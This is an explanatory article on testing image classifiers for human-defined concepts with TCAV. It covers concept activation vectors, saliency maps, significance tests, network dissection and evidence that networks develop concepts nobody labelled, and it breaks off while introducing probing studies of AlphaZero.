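# Testing a neural network for concepts it was never trained on, and who should choose the concepts

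## Networks, labels and explanations made after training

Concept-based testing examines a neural network after it has been trained. A person picks a property, such as stripes, collects examples of it, and measures whether the network's predictions respond to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017, final version 2018). Their running example was measuring how much a network's recognition of zebras depends on stripes.

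It is still an open question whether these tests can find a property that nobody trained the network to report. It is also unclear whether the person asking must supply the property, or whether researchers can extract a set of properties from the network and work from those. The answers depend on what happens inside the network between receiving the picture and producing the word "zebra".

### From a picture to a class score

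An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list chosen by people. A common choice is the list from ImageNet, a large collection of annotated photographs from the web. Its standard version has 1,000 object categories and 1,281,167 training images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). The list includes "zebra" but not "striped", so many of the training photographs are labelled "zebra" and none are labelled "striped". Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the task is not inherent in the data, since the same photographs with a different list of labels would make a different task.

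The network processes a picture in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. The first list is the picture itself, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a typical network of the period. A picture first goes through five convolutional layers, each of which slides a set of small filters across its input. It then goes through fully connected layers, where every unit uses every number from the layer before. The last of these layers outputs 1,000 numbers, one per label. Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers that each layer applies to its input, until the right label tends to get the highest number.

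A layer's activations are the list of numbers it computes for one picture. A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for every filter, so a layer with 512 filters and a 14-by-14 grid has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations for a single photograph. Nobody can read such a list directly, but it has structure. Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an early image classifier in 2014 and found that the first layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

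The last layer gives each label a number called the class score, or logit. The softmax usually then turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all labels. Explanations often use the scores from before the softmax. Suppose a classifier with only three labels gives a photograph 5 for zebra, 3 for horse and 1 for tiger. The softmax makes the probability of zebra 87%. If only the horse score changed, falling to 1, the probability of zebra would rise to 96%. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores because a label's probability can change in this way even when its own score stays the same.

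### What a gradient measures

A gradient is the set of rates at which an output changes when each number it depends on changes slightly. If the gradient of the zebra score with respect to one pixel value is 0.8, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.008. If the gradient is zero, a very small change to the pixel has almost no effect on the score.

The simplest case is a linear score, $S(I) = w^\top I + b$, where $I$ is the picture as a list of pixel values, $w$ holds one fixed weight per value and $b$ is a constant. The gradient is then just $w$, and it is the same for every picture. A deep network is far from linear, so its gradient differs from picture to picture. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximate. Close to one particular picture $I_0$, the score $S_c$ for class $c$ behaves almost like a linear one:

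$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of $w$ in a single pass through the network. The approximation holds only near $I_0$, so it predicts how the zebra score changes if someone darkens a stripe slightly, but not if someone paints the whole animal brown.

One can take a gradient with respect to a middle layer's activations as well as the pixels. Kim and colleagues do this in their test, computing how the zebra score responds to small changes in those activations.

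### Post-hoc explanations and the saliency map

A post-hoc explanation is made after training, without changing the network. The requirements tend to be modest. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) mentions, for instance, a differentiable network, so that gradients exist, or known training data. The alternative is to build the explanation in from the start, for example by training each neuron of one layer to represent a named concept. Kim and colleagues designed their test for people who already have a working network and do not want to retrain it, and the built-in approach is little help to them. However, standard training optimises for prediction, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a post-hoc explanation can succeed but that nothing in such training guarantees it.

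The saliency map is a popular post-hoc explanation for image classifiers. To make one, Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the class score at every pixel, take its absolute value, keep the largest of the three colour values and display the result as an image. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in a 2013 contest for locating objects and got an error rate of 46.4%, using a network trained on labels but not locations. The winner, whose training included locations, got 29.9%.

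Suppose the saliency map for a zebra photograph is bright across the animal's flank. The stripes, the curve of the body, the black-and-white colouring and the texture of the coat all occupy those pixels. The map has only one number for each pixel, so it does not show how much of that number is due to each property. Some properties have no particular place in the picture. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of colour and contrast, which might influence the output but which a map does not usually highlight.

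A map also covers only one photograph, whereas people who ask whether stripes mattered usually want to know about zebras in general. Kim and colleagues imagine two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other, and ask what anyone could conclude about how important ears are to the class "cat". Inspecting more maps by hand is of limited help because, as Alqaraawi and colleagues note, it is hard to tell from a map how far the score would drop if the ears were missing.

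Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 participants to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 photographs, after studying 12 example images for each. Participants who saw saliency maps alongside the examples were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for the rest (p = 0.045), a small gain on a yes-or-no question. The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When maps were present, 83.9% of the image properties that participants named as important to the network were features located on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% when maps were absent.

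Kim and colleagues tested saliency maps on a problem that should be easier, because it involved written captions, which have pixels to themselves, unlike a zebra's stripes. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each, then used photographs without the word to check whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at the saliency maps and rated the importance of both. Their ratings identified the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, Kim and colleagues were presenting a rival method, and each worker saw only four images per task, so the figure is better treated as a warning than as a measurement of saliency maps in general.

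### Concepts, input features and neurons

A concept is a property that a person can recognise in an input, such as stripes, whether or not it was ever a label. Definitions vary in breadth. Li's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* includes "any abstraction, such as a color, an object, or even an idea". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), defines concepts as notions that natural language can describe, and adds that they need not be among the output labels. It also quotes a narrower definition from Poeta and colleagues, which requires a concept to be important to the model's decision. That definition is awkward for testing, since one would have to establish that stripes matter to the network before calling them a concept.

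Whether something is a label depends on the network. "Zebra" is a label for the ImageNet classifier, but it would only be a concept for a network that sorts photographs into "savannah" and "forest".

An input feature is one of the numbers that enter the network, in this case a colour value at one pixel. No single pixel is striped. Stripes are a relation among many pixels, and they can turn up anywhere in the frame, on a zebra or on a shirt. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats the difference as one of vocabulary: a concept-based explanation uses attributes whose meaning people have defined, where a saliency map uses raw data features. (Confusingly, interpretability researchers also use "feature" for a pattern in a network's activations, which is a different thing from an input feature.)

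A neuron is one unit of one layer, and its activation is one entry in the layer's list. Some neurons seem to match a concept. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of text-processing networks in which researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotes, brackets or the length of a line. Bau and colleagues made the search systematic for images with a method called network dissection, which Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) explain step by step in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. The method needs pictures in which someone has outlined the concept. In each picture, researchers mark the area where a filter's activation exceeds a threshold and compare it with the outlined area. They then divide the overlap of the two areas by their union, both summed over all the pictures. If a filter is active on 300 pixels and stripes cover 400, with 200 in common, the score is 200/500,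 or 0.4. A filter that scores above a chosen cut-off counts as representing the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites another common criterion, under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can sort inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

But neurons often match concepts only loosely. Fong and colleagues found that a weighted combination of filters represents a concept better than a single filter does. Mu and colleagues found that a compound such as "water or river, but not blue" can describe a filter more accurately than one word. For these reasons, most methods now represent a concept such as stripes as a direction in the layer's activations, with one weight for every neuron, rather than looking for a single stripes neuron. The concept activation vector that Kim and colleagues compute from examples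 is one such direction.

### Concepts from the user and concepts from the model

A researcher who wants such a direction can start from the concept or from the network. A user-defined concept is one that a person specifies with examples or in words. The examples need not be numerous or come from the training data. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine for some of their concepts. A discovered concept is a pattern that a method extracts from the activations without anyone specifying it first. The method might group similar activations or train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a small number of active parts. Someone then looks at the inputs in which the pattern is strong and names it.

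Both routes take human work, at different points. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), which deals with misleading artefacts in medical images, recommends neither outright. Researchers who have labelled examples of an artefact can estimate its direction straight away. Discovery needs no labels, but a person has to inspect the results to find out which direction, if any, corresponds to the artefact. In their review of computer vision, Lee and colleagues add that discovery covers the contents of the activations more completely but may return patterns that nobody can interpret. With the zebra classifier, a user who suspects stripes can test for them at once, but will learn nothing about the grass in the background unless they also think to test for grass. A discovery method might find the grass without anyone having thought of it, but might return nothing that a person would call stripes.

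## Testing a user's own concept with concept activation vectors

A user who suspects that a zebra classifier relies on stripes can check with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced. The user supplies pictures of striped things, and the method uses them to find a direction in the activations of one layer. It then computes the fraction of zebra photographs whose zebra score would rise if their activations moved slightly in that direction. This gives a single number for the whole class.

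### From example pictures to a direction

The probe dataset combines pictures that show the concept, such as striped shirts, fabrics and animals for the concept of stripes, with random photographs that serve as counterexamples. Concept pictures are usually scarcer than random photographs, which are available in almost any number from collections such as ImageNet. Broden, an annotated image collection that many researchers use for concept pictures, has about 50 examples per concept on average, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025).

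The user picks a layer, runs all the pictures through the network up to that layer, and records the activations. For a convolutional layer, the user unrolls the grids of all the filters into one long list per picture. The user then trains a probe to tell the two halves apart from these lists alone. The probe is a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

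Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. The random photographs cluster around (2, 3) and the striped ones around (5, 7). The trained probe might then put a picture on the striped side whenever

$$0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 > 6.1$$

A picture with activations (4, 6) has a total of 7.2, so it counts as striped. The points with a total of exactly 6.1 form the boundary, which is a line here and a hyperplane in a layer with more neurons. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular, or "normal", to the boundary and points towards the concept side. Its components are the probe's weights, so here it is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1$. Kim and colleagues use CAVs of length 1 so that steps along different CAVs are equally long.

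There are several ways to find the direction. The original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. Logistic regression is another common choice. The simplest method needs no training. It subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. In the example this gives (5, 7) − (2, 3) = (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. With real activations, the methods may not give exactly the same direction, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that their vectors were very similar. They also cite a measurement by Schmalwasser and colleagues in which subtracting averages was about 46 times faster.

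Whatever the method, the CAV depends on the pictures used to compute it. A different set of striped pictures would give a somewhat different vector, and if most of them showed fabric, the vector might partly represent fabric.

A CAV is also specific to one layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) prove in *Explaining Explainability* that a vector in one layer can have the same effect on every input as a vector in a later layer only if the computation between the two layers has a very restricted mathematical form. A ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not have this form if activations can take any value. The paper therefore recommends computing CAVs for several layers.

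The probe's accuracy on pictures outside its training set helps the user choose layers. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects and people became more accurate in the higher layers. Nicolson and colleagues report that such probes typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy, and they concentrate on CAVs from probes that reach at least 90%.

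### From a direction to a score

The next step needs a different set of pictures, the members of the class under study. For each zebra photograph, the user computes the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations of the chosen layer. This gives one number per neuron. Multiplying each by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products gives the directional derivative, $S$, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

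$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activations of layer $l$ for picture $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$. The vector $v$ is the CAV for concept $C$ in that layer. The fraction is the change in the class score after adding a tiny amount $\epsilon$ of the CAV to the activations, divided by $\epsilon$. The product on the right gives the same answer without having to change the activations.

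With the CAV from before, four zebra photographs might give these results:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 | 1.0 |

Moving the activations by 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.02 for the first photograph and lower it by about 0.002 for the second.

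The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S$ is above zero:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of pictures with label $k$. Three of the four photographs have a positive $S$, so the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score for nearly every picture, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

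The gradients for the zebra photographs and the CAV for stripes are computed independently, so a user who already has the gradients for a layer can try another concept by training one more probe and repeating the multiplication.

*TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library Captum, runs the test on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Kim and colleagues also used. It uses 120 striped pictures, sets of 120 random pictures, and 50 zebra photographs. The tutorial replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients, an average of gradients along a path from a blank input to the photograph. The striped concept scores 0.98 or 1.00 in all three layers tested, with either of two random sets as counterexamples.

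The score is always exactly 0 or 1 for a layer followed only by linear operations. The gradient, and therefore $S$, is then the same for every photograph, so even a weak effect puts all the photographs on the same side of zero. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

### Counting signs and losing sizes

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each $S$. In the example, the values 2.0, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 average 0.875. If they were 0.02, −2.0, 0.07 and 0.1 instead, the average would be about −0.45, because the one negative effect is much larger than the three positive ones, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. A score of 0.9 for stripes and 0.6 for grass therefore means that stripes push the zebra score upwards in more of the photographs, not that they have a larger effect on it.

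Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. Captum reports such a measure next to the share of positive signs. In one layer, the share for stripes is 1.00 with both random sets, while the magnitude is 2.20 with one and 1.08 with the other. This suggests some caution about the magnitude, which was less repeatable than the sign here, though two runs are not much evidence.

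But the sign of a sensitivity can also be unstable. Suppose the user draws new random photographs and gets the CAV (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), a turn of about 16 degrees. The four sensitivities become 2.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The second photograph's sensitivity has changed only from −0.2 to 0.2, but because it is now positive, the TCAV score rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

Wenkmann and Garreau analysed this mathematically. As the number $N$ of random pictures grows, the variances of the CAV and of $S$ for each photograph fall roughly in proportion to $1/N$, but the variance of the TCAV score may fall at first and then level off. They attribute this mainly to photographs whose $S$ is at or near zero, because the sign of $S$ can change however precisely the user estimates the CAV. They saw the same pattern in most of their experiments, which covered image classifiers, a network for tabular data,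 language models and models that combine images with text. They warn that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

They advise dividing the random pictures among several runs, computing a CAV and a score from each, and averaging the scores. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls in proportion to $1/s$. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) instead recommend putting all the pictures into one CAV and changing how photographs are counted. They count each photograph as $\Phi(\alpha S)$ instead of 0 or 1. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 for large negative numbers, through 0.5 at zero, to 1 for large positive ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets how steep the rise is, and a very large $\alpha$ gives the original TCAV score again.

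With $\alpha = 1$, the four photographs in the example count as 0.98, 0.42, 0.76 and 0.84 under the first CAV, averaging about 0.75. Under the second CAV they count as 0.99, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.66, averaging 0.74. Changing the random pictures moved the original score by 0.25 but has almost no effect on this one.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the original count, and averaging makes that count more stable. Schnoor and colleagues show that a suitable $\alpha$ gives the same expected score as averaging, with no more variance and only one CAV to train. Their proof assumes that the errors in the CAV follow a normal distribution and that the user knows how large they are. With another choice of $\alpha$, equivalent to dividing each $S$ by its own standard error, each photograph contributes the estimated probability that its true $S$ is positive.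 This is easier to interpret than a bare share, but it still describes only the sign of $S$.

Another limitation is that the gradient describes only very small changes. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, instead move the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and record how much the class probability changes. To compare the two approaches, they trained a network on slides of lymph node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones, so that contrast became a useful clue. They then measured the network's sensitivity to contrast in each slide directly, by changing the contrast by 3% and recording how far the prediction moved. In an early layer, $S$ put pairs of slides in the right order of sensitivity only 45% of the time, compared with 92% for the fixed step and 50% for guessing. In three deeper layers, $S$ was right 68 to 70% of the time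 and the fixed step 83 to 91%. These results are a reason not to read much into the $S$ of a single picture, but they don't show that TCAV fails at its intended task, since Kim and colleagues designed it to describe whole classes.

### Telling a concept from a random set of pictures

Any set of pictures will produce a CAV. Suppose the user has 30 striped pictures and 30 random ones, and the layer has 100,352 activations. The probe has far more weights than pictures to separate, so it can almost always find a boundary that splits the two sets perfectly. This would be just as true if the 30 "striped" pictures were random too. The normal to that boundary would still be a CAV, and it would give every zebra photograph an $S$ and the class a TCAV score. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a concept matters.

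Kim and colleagues check for this by repetition. They keep the concept pictures, draw a new random set, train a new CAV and compute a new score, typically 500 times. They reason that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across the runs. A two-sided t-test then compares the average of the scores with 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T/\sqrt{500}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average and $s_T$ the standard deviation of the 500 scores. The test is two-sided because a concept may push the class score down as well as up. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes up for testing several hypotheses by dividing the significance threshold by their number, $m$. They set $m = 2$, so the conventional threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. In one GoogLeNet layer, the concept "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test, and they discarded it.

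This test is easy to pass. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of about 0.009, so any average more than 0.02 away from 0.5 passes. A concept with an average score of 0.53 would therefore count as significant. Repetition also helps less than it might seem to, because every run uses the same concept pictures. An accidental peculiarity of those 30 pictures would affect all 500 CAVs in much the same way, making the scores consistent even if the pictures had nothing in common that a person would recognise.

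Pfau and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They chose pairs of a concept and a class in which the concept should not matter, matching colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". TCAV's t-test gave a significant result in every case, both before and after correction for multiple tests. They attribute this to the scores of meaningless vectors, which vary more than the t-test assumes and do not follow a normal distribution.

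Pfau and colleagues propose a permutation test instead. It shuffles the concept labels among the pictures and trains a CAV on the shuffled labels, repeating this 500 times to see what scores arise by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose effect is at least as large as the real CAV's. Combined with their fixed step, the test gave false positives in 5% of cases for aprons and 13% for sharks, and in none after correction. Combined with TCAV's own measure of sensitivity, it still gave a rate of 60% for sharks before correction, so the t-test was not the only cause of false positives. Some of these "false" positives may be real, however. Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs because an effect seemed unlikely, but nobody knows for certain that the network ignores colour when it recognises aprons.

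Later users of TCAV mostly keep a t-test but compare the concept's scores with those of random vectors instead of with 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs for each concept, each with a new random set, and also train CAVs that separate one random set from another. They compare the two groups' average scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and a concept passes if the p-value is below 0.01. The random CAVs' scores often average close to 0.5, but the user no longer has to assume that they do. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), a paper on discovering concepts, describes the same kind of control group.

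The comparison with random vectors is an improvement because it uses scores that meaningless directions produced in the same network. But it still compares averages, so with enough runs a very small difference becomes statistically significant. The permutation test is stricter in this respect because it compares the concept's score with the whole spread of chance scores.

### Relative concept activation vectors

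The counterexamples can also be pictures of a related concept instead of random photographs. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions, and a user may want to know which of the two matters more. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe on pictures of brown hair against pictures of black hair, which gives a relative CAV that points from black hair towards brown hair. The method also works for more than two concepts. For stripes, the counterexamples could be a mixture of dotted and meshed textures.

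A relative score depends on which concept it is measured against. Swapping the two concepts reverses the CAV, which reverses the sign of every $S$, so their two scores add up to 1 (unless some $S$ is exactly zero). If brown hair scores 0.9 against black hair for some class, then black hair scores 0.1 against brown hair. These scores show only that moving from black towards brown tends to raise the class score. Black hair might still raise it compared with random photographs, though less than brown does, or both colours might lower it.

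This matters for reading the best-known results of 2018, because many of them are relative scores.

### The experiments of 2018

Kim and colleagues first checked by eye whether their CAVs matched the intended concepts. They sorted pictures by how closely each picture's activations lined up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEO pictures contained suits and ties. The top three neckties for a "model women" CAV all showed women wearing neckties. They also started from a random image and altered it step by step to increase its activation along a CAV. With CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, the resulting patterns resembled the concepts. These checks can expose a badly wrong CAV, but they depend on the viewer's judgement.

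Kim and colleagues then ran TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used ImageNet classifiers of the time. Some results matched common sense, such as red being important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The Siberian husky was important for dogsleds, but this is less striking because the husky is one of the standard 1,000 ImageNet labels. Stripes, gender and race are not among those labels, and the researchers stress on their code page that the training input included no gender or race labels. Yet the tests found the concept "female" to be highly relevant to the class "apron", and they linked ping-pong balls to one race. Stock and Cissé had earlier described the ping-pong association but had not measured it. The signal for race grew stronger towards the final layer, whereas textures such as stripes already had an influence in earlier layers.

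For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept. They found that "arms" was more important than the other concepts. This agreed with a 2015 observation by researchers at Google, who generated images of what a network associated with dumbbells and found an arm holding the weight.

It is hard to know how much these results prove. All of them had passed the t-test, but when Pfau and colleagues later repeated two of the experiments, every TCAV result was significant under that test, including those for concepts that seemed irrelevant. The original results agree with what people already suspected, which is encouraging, but nobody had an independent measure of how much GoogLeNet relied on arms or stripes.

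Kim and colleagues tried to supply such a measure with the experiment on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, meaning the probability that a picture's correct caption was replaced with a random word. In one training set the noise level was zero, so every caption matched its picture. They then used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to estimate how far it relied on the picture. They call this an approximate ground truth, since accuracy without captions is only an indirect sign of what a network uses when the caption is there.

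The TCAV test used one CAV made from the pictures of each class and another made from the captions, with all the other pixels shuffled. For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions and had high TCAV scores for the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. The TCAV scores match the accuracy results well, but the evidence comes from four networks and from concepts that are unusually easy to separate.

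The saliency-map study, in which the 50 online workers did barely better than chance, used the same networks. Kim and colleagues tested two kinds of saliency map at the two extreme noise levels. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or picked the wrong one. When one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study is evidence that people misread these saliency maps, but it doesn't show how well they would have understood TCAV scores, because no group of workers looked at those instead.

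In a small trial described in an appendix, Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. They made a network classify an image of near-random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and a photograph of something else as a zebra with 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these false zebras were distributed differently from those for real ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of the usual scores for each class might help to flag such inputs, but they do not claim that it would be a sufficient defence.

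The last experiment used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors look for different signs at each grade, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues tested whether the network responded to the same signs. At grade 4 it largely did, with high scores for the signs that doctors use and a low score for one that they do not.

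At grade 1, the network departed from medical practice. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high TCAV score for grade 1, which was consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate. When the doctor advising Kim and colleagues saw the result, she said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1. The TCAV result let her make a specific objection in terms she used in her own work, but the method gave her no way to act on it. Kim and colleagues did not test whether reducing the network's response to these aneurysms would have corrected its grades.

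## What "never trained on" means, and when a network has such a concept

Kim and colleagues present TCAV as a test for any concept, including those that nobody considered during training. The stripes, gender and race in their experiments lacked labels but were visible in the kind of photographs the networks had trained on. TCAV results mean something different when a concept is missing from the training pictures or leaves no trace in any picture.

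### Stripes, a new road sign and the photographer's mood

Stripes appear in many ImageNet photographs and help to distinguish zebras from horses, so training can lead a network to respond to them. The network might not learn to do so, because body shape and grassy backgrounds might be enough to tell the animals apart. An accurate probe and a high TCAV score would suggest that the network learned to respond to stripes, and an inaccurate probe would suggest that it did not.

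Suppose a country introduces a purple triangular road sign with a white wave to warn of flooding. A network trained earlier to sort road signs has seen triangles, wavy lines and perhaps purple, but never this combination. The user takes 50 photographs of the new sign and trains a probe to separate them from random street scenes. The probe may well be accurate on further photographs, since the activations only need to preserve enough colour and shape to set the sign apart. But the probe may have combined the familiar features itself, without any part of the network responding specifically to flood signs. It may even have used purple alone. The user can check for this with harder counterexamples, such as purple circles and red triangles with a wave.

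A TCAV score is still useful here. If it is high for the class "slippery road", the network may treat the look of the new sign as evidence for a slippery road. (A more direct check is to show the network the new sign and read off its answer.)

Language models allow larger tests of new combinations of familiar parts, because a user can define a concept in the prompt. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, generated 48 rules about attributes that could be low, medium or high. A rule might require the second attribute to be high and the fifth to be low, and ignore the rest. They gave four openly available models 100 or 200 labelled examples of each rule, then asked about new cases, half of which satisfied the rule. The models were right 67 to 83% of the time. But when asked to state the rule, their success rate at naming exactly the relevant attributes was 0.00. They tended to list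 nearly all of the seven or eight attributes, and the rules they stated gave the right answer for only 50 to 63% of the new cases.

Liu and colleagues tested what the models wrote, not their activations, so a probe might still have found the relevant attributes in the activations. The inability to state rules was not permanent either, since a smaller model learned to state 97% of new rules after training on that task. Still, the results are a reason not to infer from fairly good predictions that a network has the concept the user defined, because a model could get many cases right just by comparing each one with similar examples.

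The photographer's mood is different because it may not affect the picture at all. A classifier normally computes the same activations whenever it receives the same picture. If a cheerful and a gloomy photographer take identical photographs, no probe can tell which is which. More generally, if $M$ is the mood, $X$ the picture and $f_l(X)$ the activations of layer $l$, then

$$I(M; f_l(X)) \le I(M; X)$$

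where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the picture reveals nothing about the mood, neither do the activations, however well the network was trained.

The software will still produce a CAV and a TCAV score for the photographer's mood. The probe's accuracy on new pictures reveals the problem. With 100 test pictures by cheerful photographers and 100 by gloomy ones, a probe performing at chance will score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of trials. If the accuracy is clearly higher, mood does leave a trace, perhaps because gloomy photographers prefer dark scenes, in which case the probe may be detecting darkness.

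### Concepts that arise without labels

There is good evidence that networks develop some concepts that nobody labelled. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training data had no labels for objects.

They first looked for the parts of a photograph that the network needed to recognise the scene. They took photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least. They stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs, and a bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstore photographs.

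They then examined individual filters. Online workers saw the 60 image regions that activated each filter most strongly, named their common theme and marked any that did not fit. In the last convolutional stage, which has 256 filters, 15 filters detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Another 115 did not detect objects. A network with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet's object labels, had fewer object detectors than the scene network and more filters for colours and parts of objects.

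Zhou and colleagues also asked why some objects got more filters than others. The number of filters for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scenes for which it was the most informative clue. They concluded that only objects informative for the task will emerge. This goes a little beyond what a correlation can show, since they did not change an object's usefulness and retrain the network, but other work fits it. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) measured how well filters detect parts of objects, and found that average precision was 6.1 percentage points lower in a network trained on scenes than in one trained to detect objects. A user can therefore expect to find a concept of stripes in a network that has to recognise zebras, but perhaps not in one that only has to tell day from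 night.

The online workers may have been too generous, since people can find a theme in almost any 60 pictures, so labels from an independent dataset give a stricter check. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a scene classifier with 365 labels, including "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane". One of its filters responded to aeroplanes. A simple threshold on this filter's activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The scene labels had probably helped indirectly, because aeroplanes are common at airfields, but they did not mark which photographs contained aeroplanes.

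Another possible explanation is chance. If researchers compare hundreds of filters with hundreds of concepts, some will match by accident. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) therefore tested whether single filters match concepts better than random combinations of filters do. Accidental matches should be about as common for both. The extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that single filters were significantly more interpretable than the random combinations.

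Image classifiers are an easy case, however, because people took the photographs and chose the labels, and human concepts may have entered the network through them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* and avoided it by studying AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They trained linear probes to predict concepts from chess theory, ranging from the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to the mobility of the pieces. Conventional chess programs contain formulas for many of these concepts, which the researchers could use to obtain the correct answers.

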